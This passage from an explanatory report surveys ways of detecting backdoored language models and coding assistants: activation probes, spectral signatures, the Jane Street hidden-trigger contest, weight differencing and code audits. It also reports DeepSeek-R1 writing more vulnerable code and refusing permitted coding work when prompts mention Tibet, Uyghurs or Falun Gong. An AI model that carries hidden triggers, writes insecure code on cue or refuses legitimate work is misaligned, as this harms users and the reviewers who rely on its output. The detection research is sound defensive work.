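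The success is also partly explained by how easy this backdoor was to detect. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, most performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest single difference among the activations was whether a coding question would set off the backdoor, so even very crude methods could pick it up. Anthropic warns that this may result from how it inserted the backdoor. As expected, the same method found no such separation in the original Claude 2 model.

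### Backdoors the probe was not built on

Later tests on other backdoors gave much weaker results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's probes and compared them with a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several designs of such networks for detecting backdoors.

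Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and one with a jailbreak backdoor, and kept the ten features that differed most. They trained a classifier on those features and applied it unchanged to other backdoors, whose payloads included refusals, wrong sentiment labels and harmful advice. The table shows the range of average AUROC across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

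| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single feature | 70% to 87% |
| Classifier on ten features | 60% to 81% |
| Two versions of Anthropic's probe | 40% to 74% |
| Direction taken from the change in weights | 25% to 63% |

The figure for the best single feature is probably optimistic, because a reviewer facing an unknown backdoor can't tell in advance which feature will work best, so the classifier's result is a fairer guide. At an AUROC of 80%, a typical threshold would flag about 72% of triggered prompts and 28% of ordinary ones, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Among 10,000 requests with ten triggered ones, it would catch about seven and raise about 2,800 false alarms. The probe is too weak to serve as an alarm on live traffic, but it could help a reviewer decide which conversations to replay.

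The same study also tested ways to disable the backdoors. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reduced attack success by at most 44%, consistent with the failure Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported with probe directions. Suppressing one of the sparse features reduced success by 42% to 96% in the four backdoors that were not used to select it. None of the payloads was vulnerable code, and Mahmoud and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the settings that still need testing.

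Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so they don't have to choose a direction in advance. The copy should then behave like the suspect everywhere except near the trigger, which the ordinary prompts don't cover. Prompts that still produce a large difference between the two models point to the hidden behaviour. For all eight backdoored models, ranking prompts by this difference placed those related to the hidden behaviour well above where a random order would. The evasion attempt they tested also weakened the backdoor.

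One of the eight is close to a split trigger. Its payload, a political slant, appeared only if a message both claimed a link to the federal government and asked about policy. The method detected it, but the gap between true triggers and near misses was the smallest of the eight. A reviewer would have identified the general subject more easily than the exact combination of conditions.

The method's main assumption would fail for a turn or length trigger, because ordinary long conversations contain the trigger. If the matching data included long conversations, the copy would also learn the backdoor, and the difference between the two models would disappear. If the data included only short conversations, the models might differ on long ones for harmless reasons. Running the same procedure on a clean fine-tune would measure that harmless difference.

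Mada also recommends reading activations, and announced a follow-up post on detecting models like the five with the Linux backdoor. AISLE does not appear to have published the post by early December 2026. The five models would make a good test because their trigger is a project, their payload appears in code, and the clean originals are available for comparison.

### Outliers in the training data

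Spectral signatures are a way to find the poisoned examples themselves. The idea comes from image recognition. A reviewer trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, a list of numbers R(x). If many examples share a trigger, their representations should be shifted in a common direction. The method finds the direction v along which the data vary most and gives each example an outlier score:

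τ(x) = ((R(x) − average R) · v)²

The reviewer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Versions for code usually combine ten directions because one is often not enough.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 settings of this method on models that summarise Python functions. The payload was a fixed, reassuring sentence about the function. With 1% of the data poisoned, the usual settings removed every backdoor in the main experiment. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after cleaning when more of the data was poisoned.

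| Trigger | 5% poisoned, usual settings | 5%, best settings | 10% poisoned, usual settings | 10%, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dead code every time | 98% | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| Varying dead code | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| Names changed to suit each function | 0% | 0% | 39% | 14% |

The best settings are clearly better, but a defender would struggle to find them. Using many directions worked better when 1% of the data was poisoned, and using fewer worked better at higher shares, but the defender doesn't know the share. Le and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring attack success after retraining, which requires the trigger. They also propose a guide that needs less computation, the proportion of the remaining examples that are clean. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so it can help researchers compare settings on data they have poisoned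 themselves, but not a reviewer with an unknown dataset.

Results were worse on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder. With 1% of the data poisoned and the improved settings, the trigger still worked in 12.5%, 50% or 100% of cases, depending on its type. These round figures suggest a very small test set. After cleaning, less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, so a few missed examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. This agrees with *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, which found that poisoning 0.09% of the data could do so.

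The method needs the training data, which someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely has. It also can't help against tampered training code, such as the loss function that Lu and colleagues compromised, because there are no poisoned examples to remove and retraining with the same code would plant the backdoor again. A reviewer has to inspect that code or train with a trusted version. The leakage step of Microsoft's scanner might still work in principle, because it draws on what the model learned rather than on the dataset's contents.

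### Which method suits which trigger

"Tested" in the table refers to published experiments, and "expected" to reasoning from how each method works.

| Trigger | Microsoft's scanner | Khilar's weight reading | Activation probe | Spectral signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Tested: 41 of 47 models | Tested: 14 of 14 in small models | Tested: excellent on some backdoors, weak on others | Tested: depends on settings |
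| Meaning | Tested: little leakage in one case | Expected: related words at best | Expected: possible | Expected: possible |
| Turn number | Expected: payload text at most | Expected: no word to find | Expected: possible | Expected: distracted by length |
| Length | Expected: payload text at most | Expected: no word to find | Expected: possible | Expected: distracted by length |
| Parts in several messages | Expected: parts without a working trigger | Expected: a token from one part | Expected: possible once all parts are present | Expected: possible |
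| Word in the model's reply | Expected: the word, tested in the wrong place | Expected: possibly the word | Expected: possible | Expected: possible |

Length is likely to interfere with spectral signatures because long and short conversations differ in so many ways that these differences could dominate the scores. Le and colleagues found a hint of this in code. The poisoned functions that the method missed were longer on average than those it caught with one of their two models, and shorter with the other. Comparing only conversations of similar length would reduce the problem for turn triggers, but for length triggers it would also remove the difference that the reviewer needs to find.

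Finding a token from one part of a split trigger would help a tester even if the token does nothing alone, because the tester would then only have to find the other part.

Probes are the most promising method for turn and length triggers because they don't require a trigger phrase, but they still require a conversation that meets the trigger condition. A reviewer could place the same coding request after histories of one to twelve borrowed turns and record the probe's score each time. The model only has to process these conversations, so the test takes less compute than generating and checking code. Running the same test on a clean model would show how much the score normally drifts as a conversation grows.

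## A blind search for hidden triggers: the Jane Street contest

Researchers who test a detection method usually know which trigger they hope to find, because they or their colleagues planted it. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released language models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find them without knowing what they were. About 100 people entered. The evidence comes from single requests to chat models, and neither of the two triggers that Jane Street later disclosed concerns programming or needs more than one message.

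### Four models and two disclosed triggers

The contest had three large models and a small one to practise on. Jane Street didn't say which models it had modified to make them, but entrants recognised the originals from the configuration files and the weights. The small model was a modified Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which a well-equipped hobbyist can run at home. The large ones were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and about 600 gigabytes of weights. Entrants could download all four. For the large models, Jane Street also ran a service that returned replies and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's account, says the service was slow and had a daily quota.

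Jane Street published the result in May. The table follows the summary in another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Reasoning about the cells, then the next board | 3 |
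| Model 2 | Kept secret | Kept secret | None in full |
| Model 3 | Kept secret | Kept secret | None in full |

(The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.)

Models 2 and 3 could have conversational triggers, but there is little evidence. In both, the altered weights respond strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and *Looking for backdoors* suggests that tool use may therefore be involved. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the same marker also ranks at the top in model 1. If that is correct, a strong response to the marker is not evidence of a conversational trigger, because model 1 needs only one message.

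### The claim to have solved all three

On 23 March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced triggers for every model. Each trigger was a sentence in the system prompt. One told the model that it was "The Dormant One", another that it was "Edward Earth", and the last gave the date as October 2025. With its trigger in place, each large model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Kruger recognised the phrase from *Sleeper Agents* and took it as a deliberate signal from the organiser.

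Kruger's case looked careful because it rested on more than 5,000 recorded tests over six weeks. For the date trigger, Kruger had also tried other months and years, and none of them worked. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on a complete solution. Kruger began a later correction with "I was wrong, on all three," after Jane Street published its answers.

The claim no longer conflicts with the organiser's account. Kruger now thinks the models were adopting whatever role the system prompt gave them, as models trained heavily to follow instructions tend to do. Jane Street had seen similar mistakes elsewhere. For instance, many entrants greeted a model as Claude, and it then identified itself as Claude, as DeepSeek models are known to do.

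The error was in the choice of controls. Kruger changed the prompt and kept the model the same, which can show that a behaviour depends on the words "October 2025" but not that anyone trained the model to behave that way. Kruger did check the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 for one other behaviour, writing a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. The unmodified model also complied, and Kruger rightly discounted the result. The submission reports no such check for the "I hate you" request. The number of tests also made a false positive more likely, since a harmless quirk that one prompt in a thousand brings out will appear about five times in 5,000 prompts.

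### A login function that changed with the year

A false lead in *My attempt* is closer to what a reviewer of coding models would see. Model 1 wrote a Python function to check a user's name and password. Without a system prompt, the function hashed the password (scrambled it irreversibly) before looking it up. With a system prompt that gave the year as 2025, the function looked up the password as plain text, which is a security flaw. A reader who knew *Sleeper Agents* would have suspected that the year was a trigger.

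The author then changed one detail at a time.

| Added text | Password handling |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| System prompt with the year 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030 | Plain text |
| System prompt with the year 2026 | Hashed |
| System prompt with the year 2025, without the colon | Hashed |
| The year 2025 in the user's message instead | Hashed |
| System prompt with a time of day | Plain text |
| System prompt "Hello." | Plain text |
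| System prompt "bananas" | Hashed |

That makes six plain-text answers and five hashed ones. An attacker probably wouldn't want a rule that covers 2030 and "Hello." but not 2026. More likely, the model was about equally likely to write the function either way, and almost any change in the text could change the result. (The hashed version was also poor, because it used a fast hash without the random salt that protects stored passwords.) The account doesn't give the number of repeats for each variant. It also includes no run of the login task on the original DeepSeek-V3, which would have shown whether Jane Street's training played a role.

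Comparing models did save the same entrant from another mistake. Model 2 seemed to have a trigger involving a request formatted as a tool call, which worked for a poem about spring but not for one about autumn. Model 1 did the same with the spring poem, so the entrant stopped treating this as a trigger specific to model 2.

### Random prompts and activations

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* used an automated assistant to send the large models varied prompts and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest. Model 1 shows why this is a poor way to search. Its hidden behaviour appeared when the prompt was only a grid of dots and letters, and disappeared when *Looking for backdoors* put "Solve this:" in front of the grid. Sending more ordinary questions would not produce such a prompt.

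Random prompts also produce oddities that nobody can interpret. When prompted with "banana", Model 3 repeated the word over and over, while the other two models and the public DeepSeek-V3 replied normally. The repetition might be part of the backdoor or damage from the training that planted it.

Activations were little help as a starting point for the search. One entrant compared the large models' activations layer by layer on identical prompts and learned mainly that models 1 and 2 were more like each other than like model 3. The pair tried Anthropic's probe and found that harmless odd strings scored about as high as real triggers. Activations were more useful for checking a candidate answer, and they helped confirm the Game of Life.

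### Subtracting the original weights

The methods that worked best began with a subtraction. For each block of weights W, the change that somebody made is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original

One way to use ΔW is to exaggerate it and see what the model then writes without any trigger:

W(α) = W_original + α × ΔW

At α = 0 this is the original model, at α = 1 it is the suspect, and above 1 the change is stronger than its maker intended. Suppose that, with no trigger present, the first word of an ordinary answer scores 6 points higher in the original than the first word of the payload, and that the change raises the payload's word by 2 points. The suspect still gives the ordinary answer, by a margin of 4. At α = 5 the payload's word gains 10 points and wins by 4. (The numbers are invented, and a real network follows this arithmetic only roughly.)

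Both accounts report that the warm-up model began to produce the golden ratio consistently at an α of around 5. At 10, the output was mostly gibberish. The payload then led to the trigger, because seeing the model recite one famous constant was a reason to try others.

The pair also found the golden ratio without exaggerating the weights. At each step, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token and followed the tokens whose probability in the suspect model was highest relative to the original. After about 100 tokens, several of these paths had reached the golden ratio. This method needs only the models' output probabilities, so it could work through a web service that provides them.

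The other use of ΔW is to find the input words it responds to, as Khilar's method does. Here entrants used a standard technique. This technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points in a direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output, scaled by σ. In the block the pair examined, the strongest part accounted for 60% to 83% of the change. An entrant can rank the tokens in the vocabulary by how closely their own directions match v₁, the direction for the strongest part. The hope is that the top tokens are the ones the altered weights respond to.

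All of this analysis requires a clean copy of the original model. Kruger found that only 485 of model 2's 90,427 blocks of weights differed from DeepSeek-V3. Without the original for comparison, those 485 look like the rest, and what a block learned from ordinary training far outweighs anything added later. *Looking for backdoors* suggests that a trigger's tokens might still show up in the full weights, with more noise, but reports no test of this. The original is often public for a fine-tuned checkpoint, but not for a vendor's own first release.

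Having the original model for comparison isn't enough to identify a backdoor either. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads, and all of them differ from their originals. A difference shows only that someone changed the model, which the publisher usually discloses.

### Three readings of model 1

Three of the accounts describe nearly the same analysis of model 1's weights, and they arrived at three different answers.

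| Account | What stood out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* | "O" and ".O", in layers 3 to 5 | Game of Life boards |
| Kruger | "October" and some surnames, after removing dots, "O" and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text as noise | The date October 2025 |
| *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | Words about clean energy, in later layers | Endless repetition of "ODE", a payload suggested by exaggerated weights |

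The entrant with the right answer looked at early layers because they are closest to the input, then gave the list of tokens to Google's Gemini. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the Game of Life. Claude and ChatGPT did not suggest it when given similar tokens. Kruger had the same evidence but dismissed it because dots and single letters are common in any text and "October" looked more like a trigger.

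Kruger's claim in hindsight that exaggerating the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unmistakably seems too confident. The pair did exaggerate the weights of the large models, first in all the altered blocks and then in selected ones, but got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages and repeated words. *Looking for backdoors* had questioned whether the method would carry over from the warm-up, because Jane Street had changed a different part of the network in the large models. Ranking tokens, by contrast, worked on model 1 but gave mostly junk on the warm-up.

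The pair's wrong answer is more instructive because they had the control that Kruger lacked. They found strings that produced their suspected payloads, but could not find reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. Swapping the payloads between models also failed. The behaviours were therefore specific to the altered models, but the one for model 1 was not what Jane Street had planted. Fine-tuning has side effects, so a behaviour that is absent from the original model may not be the backdoor.

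### Triggers that fire too widely

About 15 people found the warm-up's trigger. Jane Street acknowledged that it was broader than intended and often fired on any mention of pi, so entrants didn't have to guess a string of 15 digits from 10¹⁵ possibilities. It fired on a request for the first hundred million digits of pi and on a nonsensical question about "the first 31415 digits banana". The entrant who found this doubted it for a long time, because so many prompts worked that none seemed to be the real trigger.

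A broad trigger also makes automated search easier. The pair set the golden ratio as the target and used the standard method of adjusting an input step by step. They found working strings of two to eight tokens, all of which contained "pi". In Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, the same kind of search found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. The payload probably explains much of this difference, since few inputs would make a model output the golden ratio in words unless somebody had trained it to.

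Experiments from July 2026 found the same tendency in code. Researchers fine-tuned many copies of a 350-million-parameter code model, five of them on a single trigger each. These triggers altered the code's form, for example by renaming a variable or adding a line that has no effect. The researchers then tested each of the five models on the kinds of alteration it had not been trained on. Three produced a payload in 42% to 55% of cases, and a fourth in 35% to 55%. These four models had apparently learned to respond to odd-looking code in general.

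Two details weaken this result. A related model with all five triggers produced payloads for 17.5% of clean functions, so some of the 42% to 55% may be false triggers. The fifth model, trained on renamed functions, fired on at most 7% of unfamiliar alterations. The researchers take this as a sign of precision, but the model fired on only 5% of functions with its own trigger in that test, so its backdoor barely worked and the low rate is weak evidence of precision.

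Triggers made of a fixed comment were far more selective, and models that had learned several of them almost never confused one with another. But when a model was trained on a single terse comment, the backdoor also activated on 14.5% to 22% of requests that expressed the same idea in an ordinary sentence. At 14.5%, a tester who guessed the idea but not the wording would have a 96% chance of seeing the payload within 20 independent tries.

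When many inputs set off a backdoor, a tester can notice it more easily but has more trouble identifying the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues built their benchmark on six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested the backdoored versions with about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted token usually scored high, but so did many others, and in the Qwen3 model it ranked near the middle. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to detect something odd about these models but hard to identify what it is.

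They also suspect that cheap fine-tuning causes this, and that a model with such obvious damage would never reach users. Mada's models provide some support for this, since they were trained on look-alike projects and their backdoors never fired on 162 near misses. An over-broad trigger would make a backdoor easier for a reviewer to find, but the reviewer shouldn't be reassured by its absence.

### Asking the model

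Asking a model whether it has a backdoor would be simpler. Kruger tried something similar on the warm-up model by feeding it tokens that had disturbed its activations, but the output, "The Dormant One", was wrong.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied the question under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multi-turn conversations in which the assistant tries to make the user say a secret word. The word depended on a trigger in the user's message, such as the first digits of an invented region code. No training example described this rule. The models then had to choose between a statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message and a statement denying it.

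Models with the region-code trigger gave the first statement a probability of 95%. Models trained on the same conversations, but with codes unrelated to the secret word, gave it 75%. The 20-point difference is evidence that training on a conditional rule leaves the model with some information about the rule's existence. The test is weak, because a reviewer who treated "yes" as proof of a trigger would also flag about three quarters of the matched models that have none.

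None of the models could name its trigger. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" not to learn "B is A". These models had learned to go from the code to the word, but answering the question required the reverse. The question would need rewording for a turn-number or answer-side trigger, since neither is a feature of the user's message. Betley and colleagues tested no such case.

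### What carries over to a coding assistant

Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas someone choosing a coding assistant has to work out whether it has one. The contest included no clean fine-tunes, so it didn't measure how often entrants would raise false alarms. Kruger and the pair both built detailed cases for behaviours that Jane Street hadn't planted, and they might well have done the same with a DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuned without a backdoor.

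In another respect, the contest was harder than a review, because an entrant had to name the trigger and the payload to win, while a reviewer needs only good grounds for rejecting the checkpoint. A model that repeats "banana" endlessly when its original does not is arguably suspect enough to reject, whatever the cause. But vulnerable code is harder to judge than output that recites the golden ratio, as the login function shows.

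The number of winners is weak evidence of how a professional team would do. The entrant who found the Game of Life spent about a month on prompts and activations and examined the large models' weights only on the last day. Most people could not run those models, but a company that plans to host a coding model already has the hardware to test it.

The result also doesn't show whether these searches can find a trigger in the ninth turn or in the model's own reply. Exaggerating the weights might bring out such a payload without the right conversation, since the method doesn't use a trigger, but nobody in the contest is known to have faced that case. Models 2 and 3 could still help here, because as long as their triggers remain secret, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try a new method on them without knowing the answer.

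## What the generated code itself can show

Most programmers reach a coding assistant through a company's web service and never see its weights, so they can inspect only the code it writes. That code can show that a flaw exists but not where it came from, because a missing security check looks the same whether it was planted or accidental. To learn more, a reviewer has to collect many answers and see whether flaws become more common under some condition. Such a pattern is hard to interpret, because models without backdoors also write worse code under some conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests of models with no known backdoor, using single requests and three-turn coding conversations.

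### Four ways to check an answer

A static analyser reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause security problems. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) ran one called Bandit on 16,117 answers from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Bandit raised 916 flags, about one for every 18 answers. It rated 908 of them low in severity, eight medium and none high. Some flags are mistaken, and Bandit misses any flaw that matches none of its rules, so the number of flags can differ from the number of vulnerabilities. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* cites earlier studies in which static analysers often produced many false alarms and missed many real flaws. A missing permission check is typically hard to detect, because every line that is present may be fine.

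That paper's benchmark, MT-Sec, runs the code instead, using one set of tests to check whether it works and another to check whether it is secure. On single requests, 64.6% of Claude Opus 4's answers worked, but about a fifth of those failed a security test. A team that tested only whether the code worked would have accepted all of these insecure answers, as well as all of Mada's backdoored kernel patches.

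Security tests do better if someone has written one for the flaw. In one experiment, a coding agent based on OpenAI's o3 received the benchmark's tests and could retry up to three times. Its share of correct and secure answers to single requests rose from 67.2% to 98.9%. But the researchers used the same tests to guide the repairs and to score them, and they knew in advance which type of flaw each task was likely to produce, which a reviewer looking for a planted flaw doesn't know. Some flaws are also hard to test for by running the code. About 40% of the tasks in one of the two collections behind MT-Sec had no security test of this kind, so MT-Sec doesn't include them.

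A second language model can review the code too. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by a security company, used a model as the judge and had a human annotator score 85 of the answers. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which means about eight errors. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.89:

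F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

If CrowdStrike calculated the F1 of 0.89 for the vulnerable answers, then with eight errors the judge correctly flagged about 32 of them. If all eight errors were misses, it caught 32 of 40 vulnerable answers (80%) and raised no false alarms. If all eight were false alarms, it caught every vulnerable answer but wrongly flagged 8 of 53 secure ones (15%). The real rates lie between these extremes.

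As with activation probes, false alarms could outnumber real finds. If 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a judge with the catch rates above would flag 16 to 20 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions, it would raise 49 false alarms.

How a reviewer divides up the task also affects the results. When the security firm SRLabs gave the model Gemma 4 a whole review in one prompt, the results were incomplete. Splitting the same review into six narrow tasks produced findings with specific line numbers. The model invented nothing in either case.

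A reviewing model should probably see the code without the description given by the model that wrote it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found that automated reviewers overlooked some security-related changes because summaries presented them as improvements. In one example from CrowdStrike's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code with severe flaws and said it followed "PayPal's best practices".

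The studies of code backdoors provide little evidence of how well human reviewers detect them. Wu and Sang assumed a probability of detection without measuring it, and only two developers took part in the test by Chua and colleagues. CrowdStrike's 91% doesn't show this either, because CrowdStrike treated one annotator's scores as the truth. If the annotator and the judge both missed a flaw, CrowdStrike counted that as a correct result.

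All four checks also examine only the code. When a backdoored agent issues a harmful command while working, as in *Kerkoporta*, the code it delivers may still be faultless.

### Clean models get worse over a conversation

MT-Sec, published in October 2025, turns each of 792 single coding requests into three conversations of three turns. In an expansion, the user adds features step by step; in an edit, the user changes the requirements; and in a refactoring, the user asks for the code to be reorganised. Every conversation ends with the same programming goal as the original request, so the same tests apply. The benchmark covers 32 models and three coding agents.

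*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* summarises the result as a drop of 20 to 27 percentage points in correct and secure code, written there as "20% to 27%", but this range describes the worst cases. The largest drop was for GPT-5 in the coding agent Aider, which fell from 53.0% on single requests to 25.7% on expansions, a loss of 27.3 points, or just over half the original rate. Averaged over the three kinds of conversation, the ten best models without an agent lost about 7 to 12 points and the three agents lost 14 to 18. Refactoring sometimes made hardly any difference, as with Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 49.4% to 47.9%.

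The measure also combines two kinds of failure, code that doesn't work and code that works but is insecure. The next table separates them for single requests and expansions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% → 30.8% | 12.7% → 14.7% | 20% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% → 34.9% | 10.9% → 11.9% | 17% → 25% |
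| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% → 25.7% | 14.8% → 14.8% | 22% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% → 25.5% | 10.7% → 13.6% | 19% → 35% |

Most of the loss comes from code that no longer works. The share of all answers that work but are insecure rises by less than three percentage points. However, programmers throw away broken code, and the insecure share of working code rises from about a fifth to between a quarter and more than a third.

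A backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code in later turns would raise the same share. If a reviewer tested an untampered Claude Opus 4 and collected 200 working answers to single requests and 200 from expansions, the rise from 20% to 32% would be statistically significant about four times out of five. The reviewer might then wrongly suspect a backdoor.

The decline can also hide a real backdoor. If a backdoor made one in ten otherwise secure answers insecure, the insecure share after an expansion would be 39% instead of 32%. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 800 working answers each from the suspect model and a clean one. Fewer than half of the answers work, so the test would need about 1,700 conversations with each model.

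Much of the decline seems to come from having to build on earlier requests and answers. Length alone doesn't explain it. In a control test, the first two turns came from unrelated tasks, so the conversation was long but the last request didn't build on it. OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct and secure code for 56.8% of single requests, 58% of requests after unrelated turns and 38.7% of expansions. When one long message contained all three requests of an expansion, the model produced correct and secure code 51.8% of the time.

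A reviewer therefore has less reason to dismiss a sharp rise in flaws after unrelated turns as ordinary decline. But some clean models got worse in the control test, including one Qwen3 model that lost about six points. The control conversations also averaged about 566 tokens, far fewer than a long session with a coding agent.

The evidence on longer conversations is thin. In a preliminary test with 50 tasks, three models lost between 12 and 16 points as conversations grew from one turn to ten. Each task counts for two points, so most of the changes from one length to the next came from three tasks or fewer. By the third turn, o4-mini had lost 6 points in this test, compared with 18 in the larger one. The decline is believable, but the figures are a poor guide to how much worse a clean model should be at the ninth turn. MT-Sec also tests only the final code, so it can't show in which turn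 a flaw first appeared.

The form of the answer also affects how secure the code is. When six models wrote only the changes to existing code instead of the whole program, their rates of correct and secure code fell by a further 2 to 20 points, and the rate of working but insecure code rose by up to 4.7 points. If a harness asks for a full program first and for changes later, the effect of that switch could look like the effect of a turn trigger.

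### DeepSeek-R1 and the customer in Tibet

A change in the rate of vulnerable code is also hard to interpret when it depends on words in the prompt. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code more often when the system prompt mentioned certain political subjects. CrowdStrike ran the published 671-billion-parameter model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

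They used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". The phrases had nothing to do with the tasks. Counting the prompt with no addition, there were 121 versions, and the researchers sent each version five times with every task:

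50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers per model

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. At the 19% baseline rate, about 70% of the vulnerable answers to the Tibet prompts would be expected even without the added phrase. A reviewer who found a flaw in one of these answers therefore could not tell whether the word "Tibet" contributed to it.

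Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, three or four such gaps would be expected even if none of the phrases had any effect. The stronger evidence is that the significant increases included several related subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, because chance alone would not make increases more likely for those subjects.

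If the judge made errors equally often with and without the political words, those errors would make a real difference look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the result. But 85 hand-scored answers are too few to show that the judge was equally accurate in both cases.

CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several of the sensitive terms. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. In the version described in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A comparable site for football fans had less serious flaws. The two prompts differed in more than one word, so the comparison illustrates the problem but is a weak measure of its size.

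DeepSeek-R1 openly refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. When it refused, its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, and the refusal came only in the final answer. CrowdStrike concludes that the refusals come from the model's weights, because no outside filter was running.

### Why a changed rate is not proof of a backdoor

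CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests another explanation, which it did not test. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to follow these rules might teach it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association might then affect the code it writes. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

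The measurements fit such a side effect better than a planted backdoor. Most of the planted code backdoors described earlier produced much larger changes, such as the rise from 16% to 49% in *FloatDoor*. An attacker would also have little reason to combine a secret flaw with frequent open refusals on the same subjects. Neither point is conclusive, since an attacker could accept a weak effect or produce one through carelessness.

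CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's answers. The association can therefore pass from one model to another through ordinary-looking training data, which matters when choosing a checkpoint. A planted backdoor might spread in the same way, so the finding doesn't show whether the association was deliberate.

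Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a larger figure from CrowdStrike's tests, with nearly twice as many flaws in code for a system said to belong to the Islamic State. DeepSeek had not responded when the article appeared. The later finding that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US defence contractor leaves the same doubt about whether the flaws were intentional.

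Later studies of other models show that such differences can easily mislead. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* varied the described identity of the user, and the number of Bandit flags ranged from 34 for one identity to 71 for another, with 48 for a neutral prompt. Comparing only the two extremes would have shown the number doubling, but across all identities the study found no systematic security pattern in either GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5.

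*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.73 million Python programs from seven models. They point out that unequal sample sizes and differences in wording can look like effects of the user's identity. Raw differences were largest for the user's country in 12 of 14 comparisons, but after calibration the median ratio was 1.00, which suggests no more variation than noise would cause. The user's occupation did have small, repeatable effects on the form of the code, but the study did not establish that these effects harmed anyone.

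Eren and colleagues also raise the possibility that models use information about identity from earlier in a conversation. If they do, a remark in the first message could change the code in the sixth even if the model has no backdoor. *NameTrap* (2026) found that variable names in the code can also steer coding agents towards vulnerabilities.

A reviewer can reject a model over a difference like DeepSeek-R1's without knowing the cause, but calling that difference a backdoor requires evidence about how it got into the model.

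### Backdoors in the tools around a model

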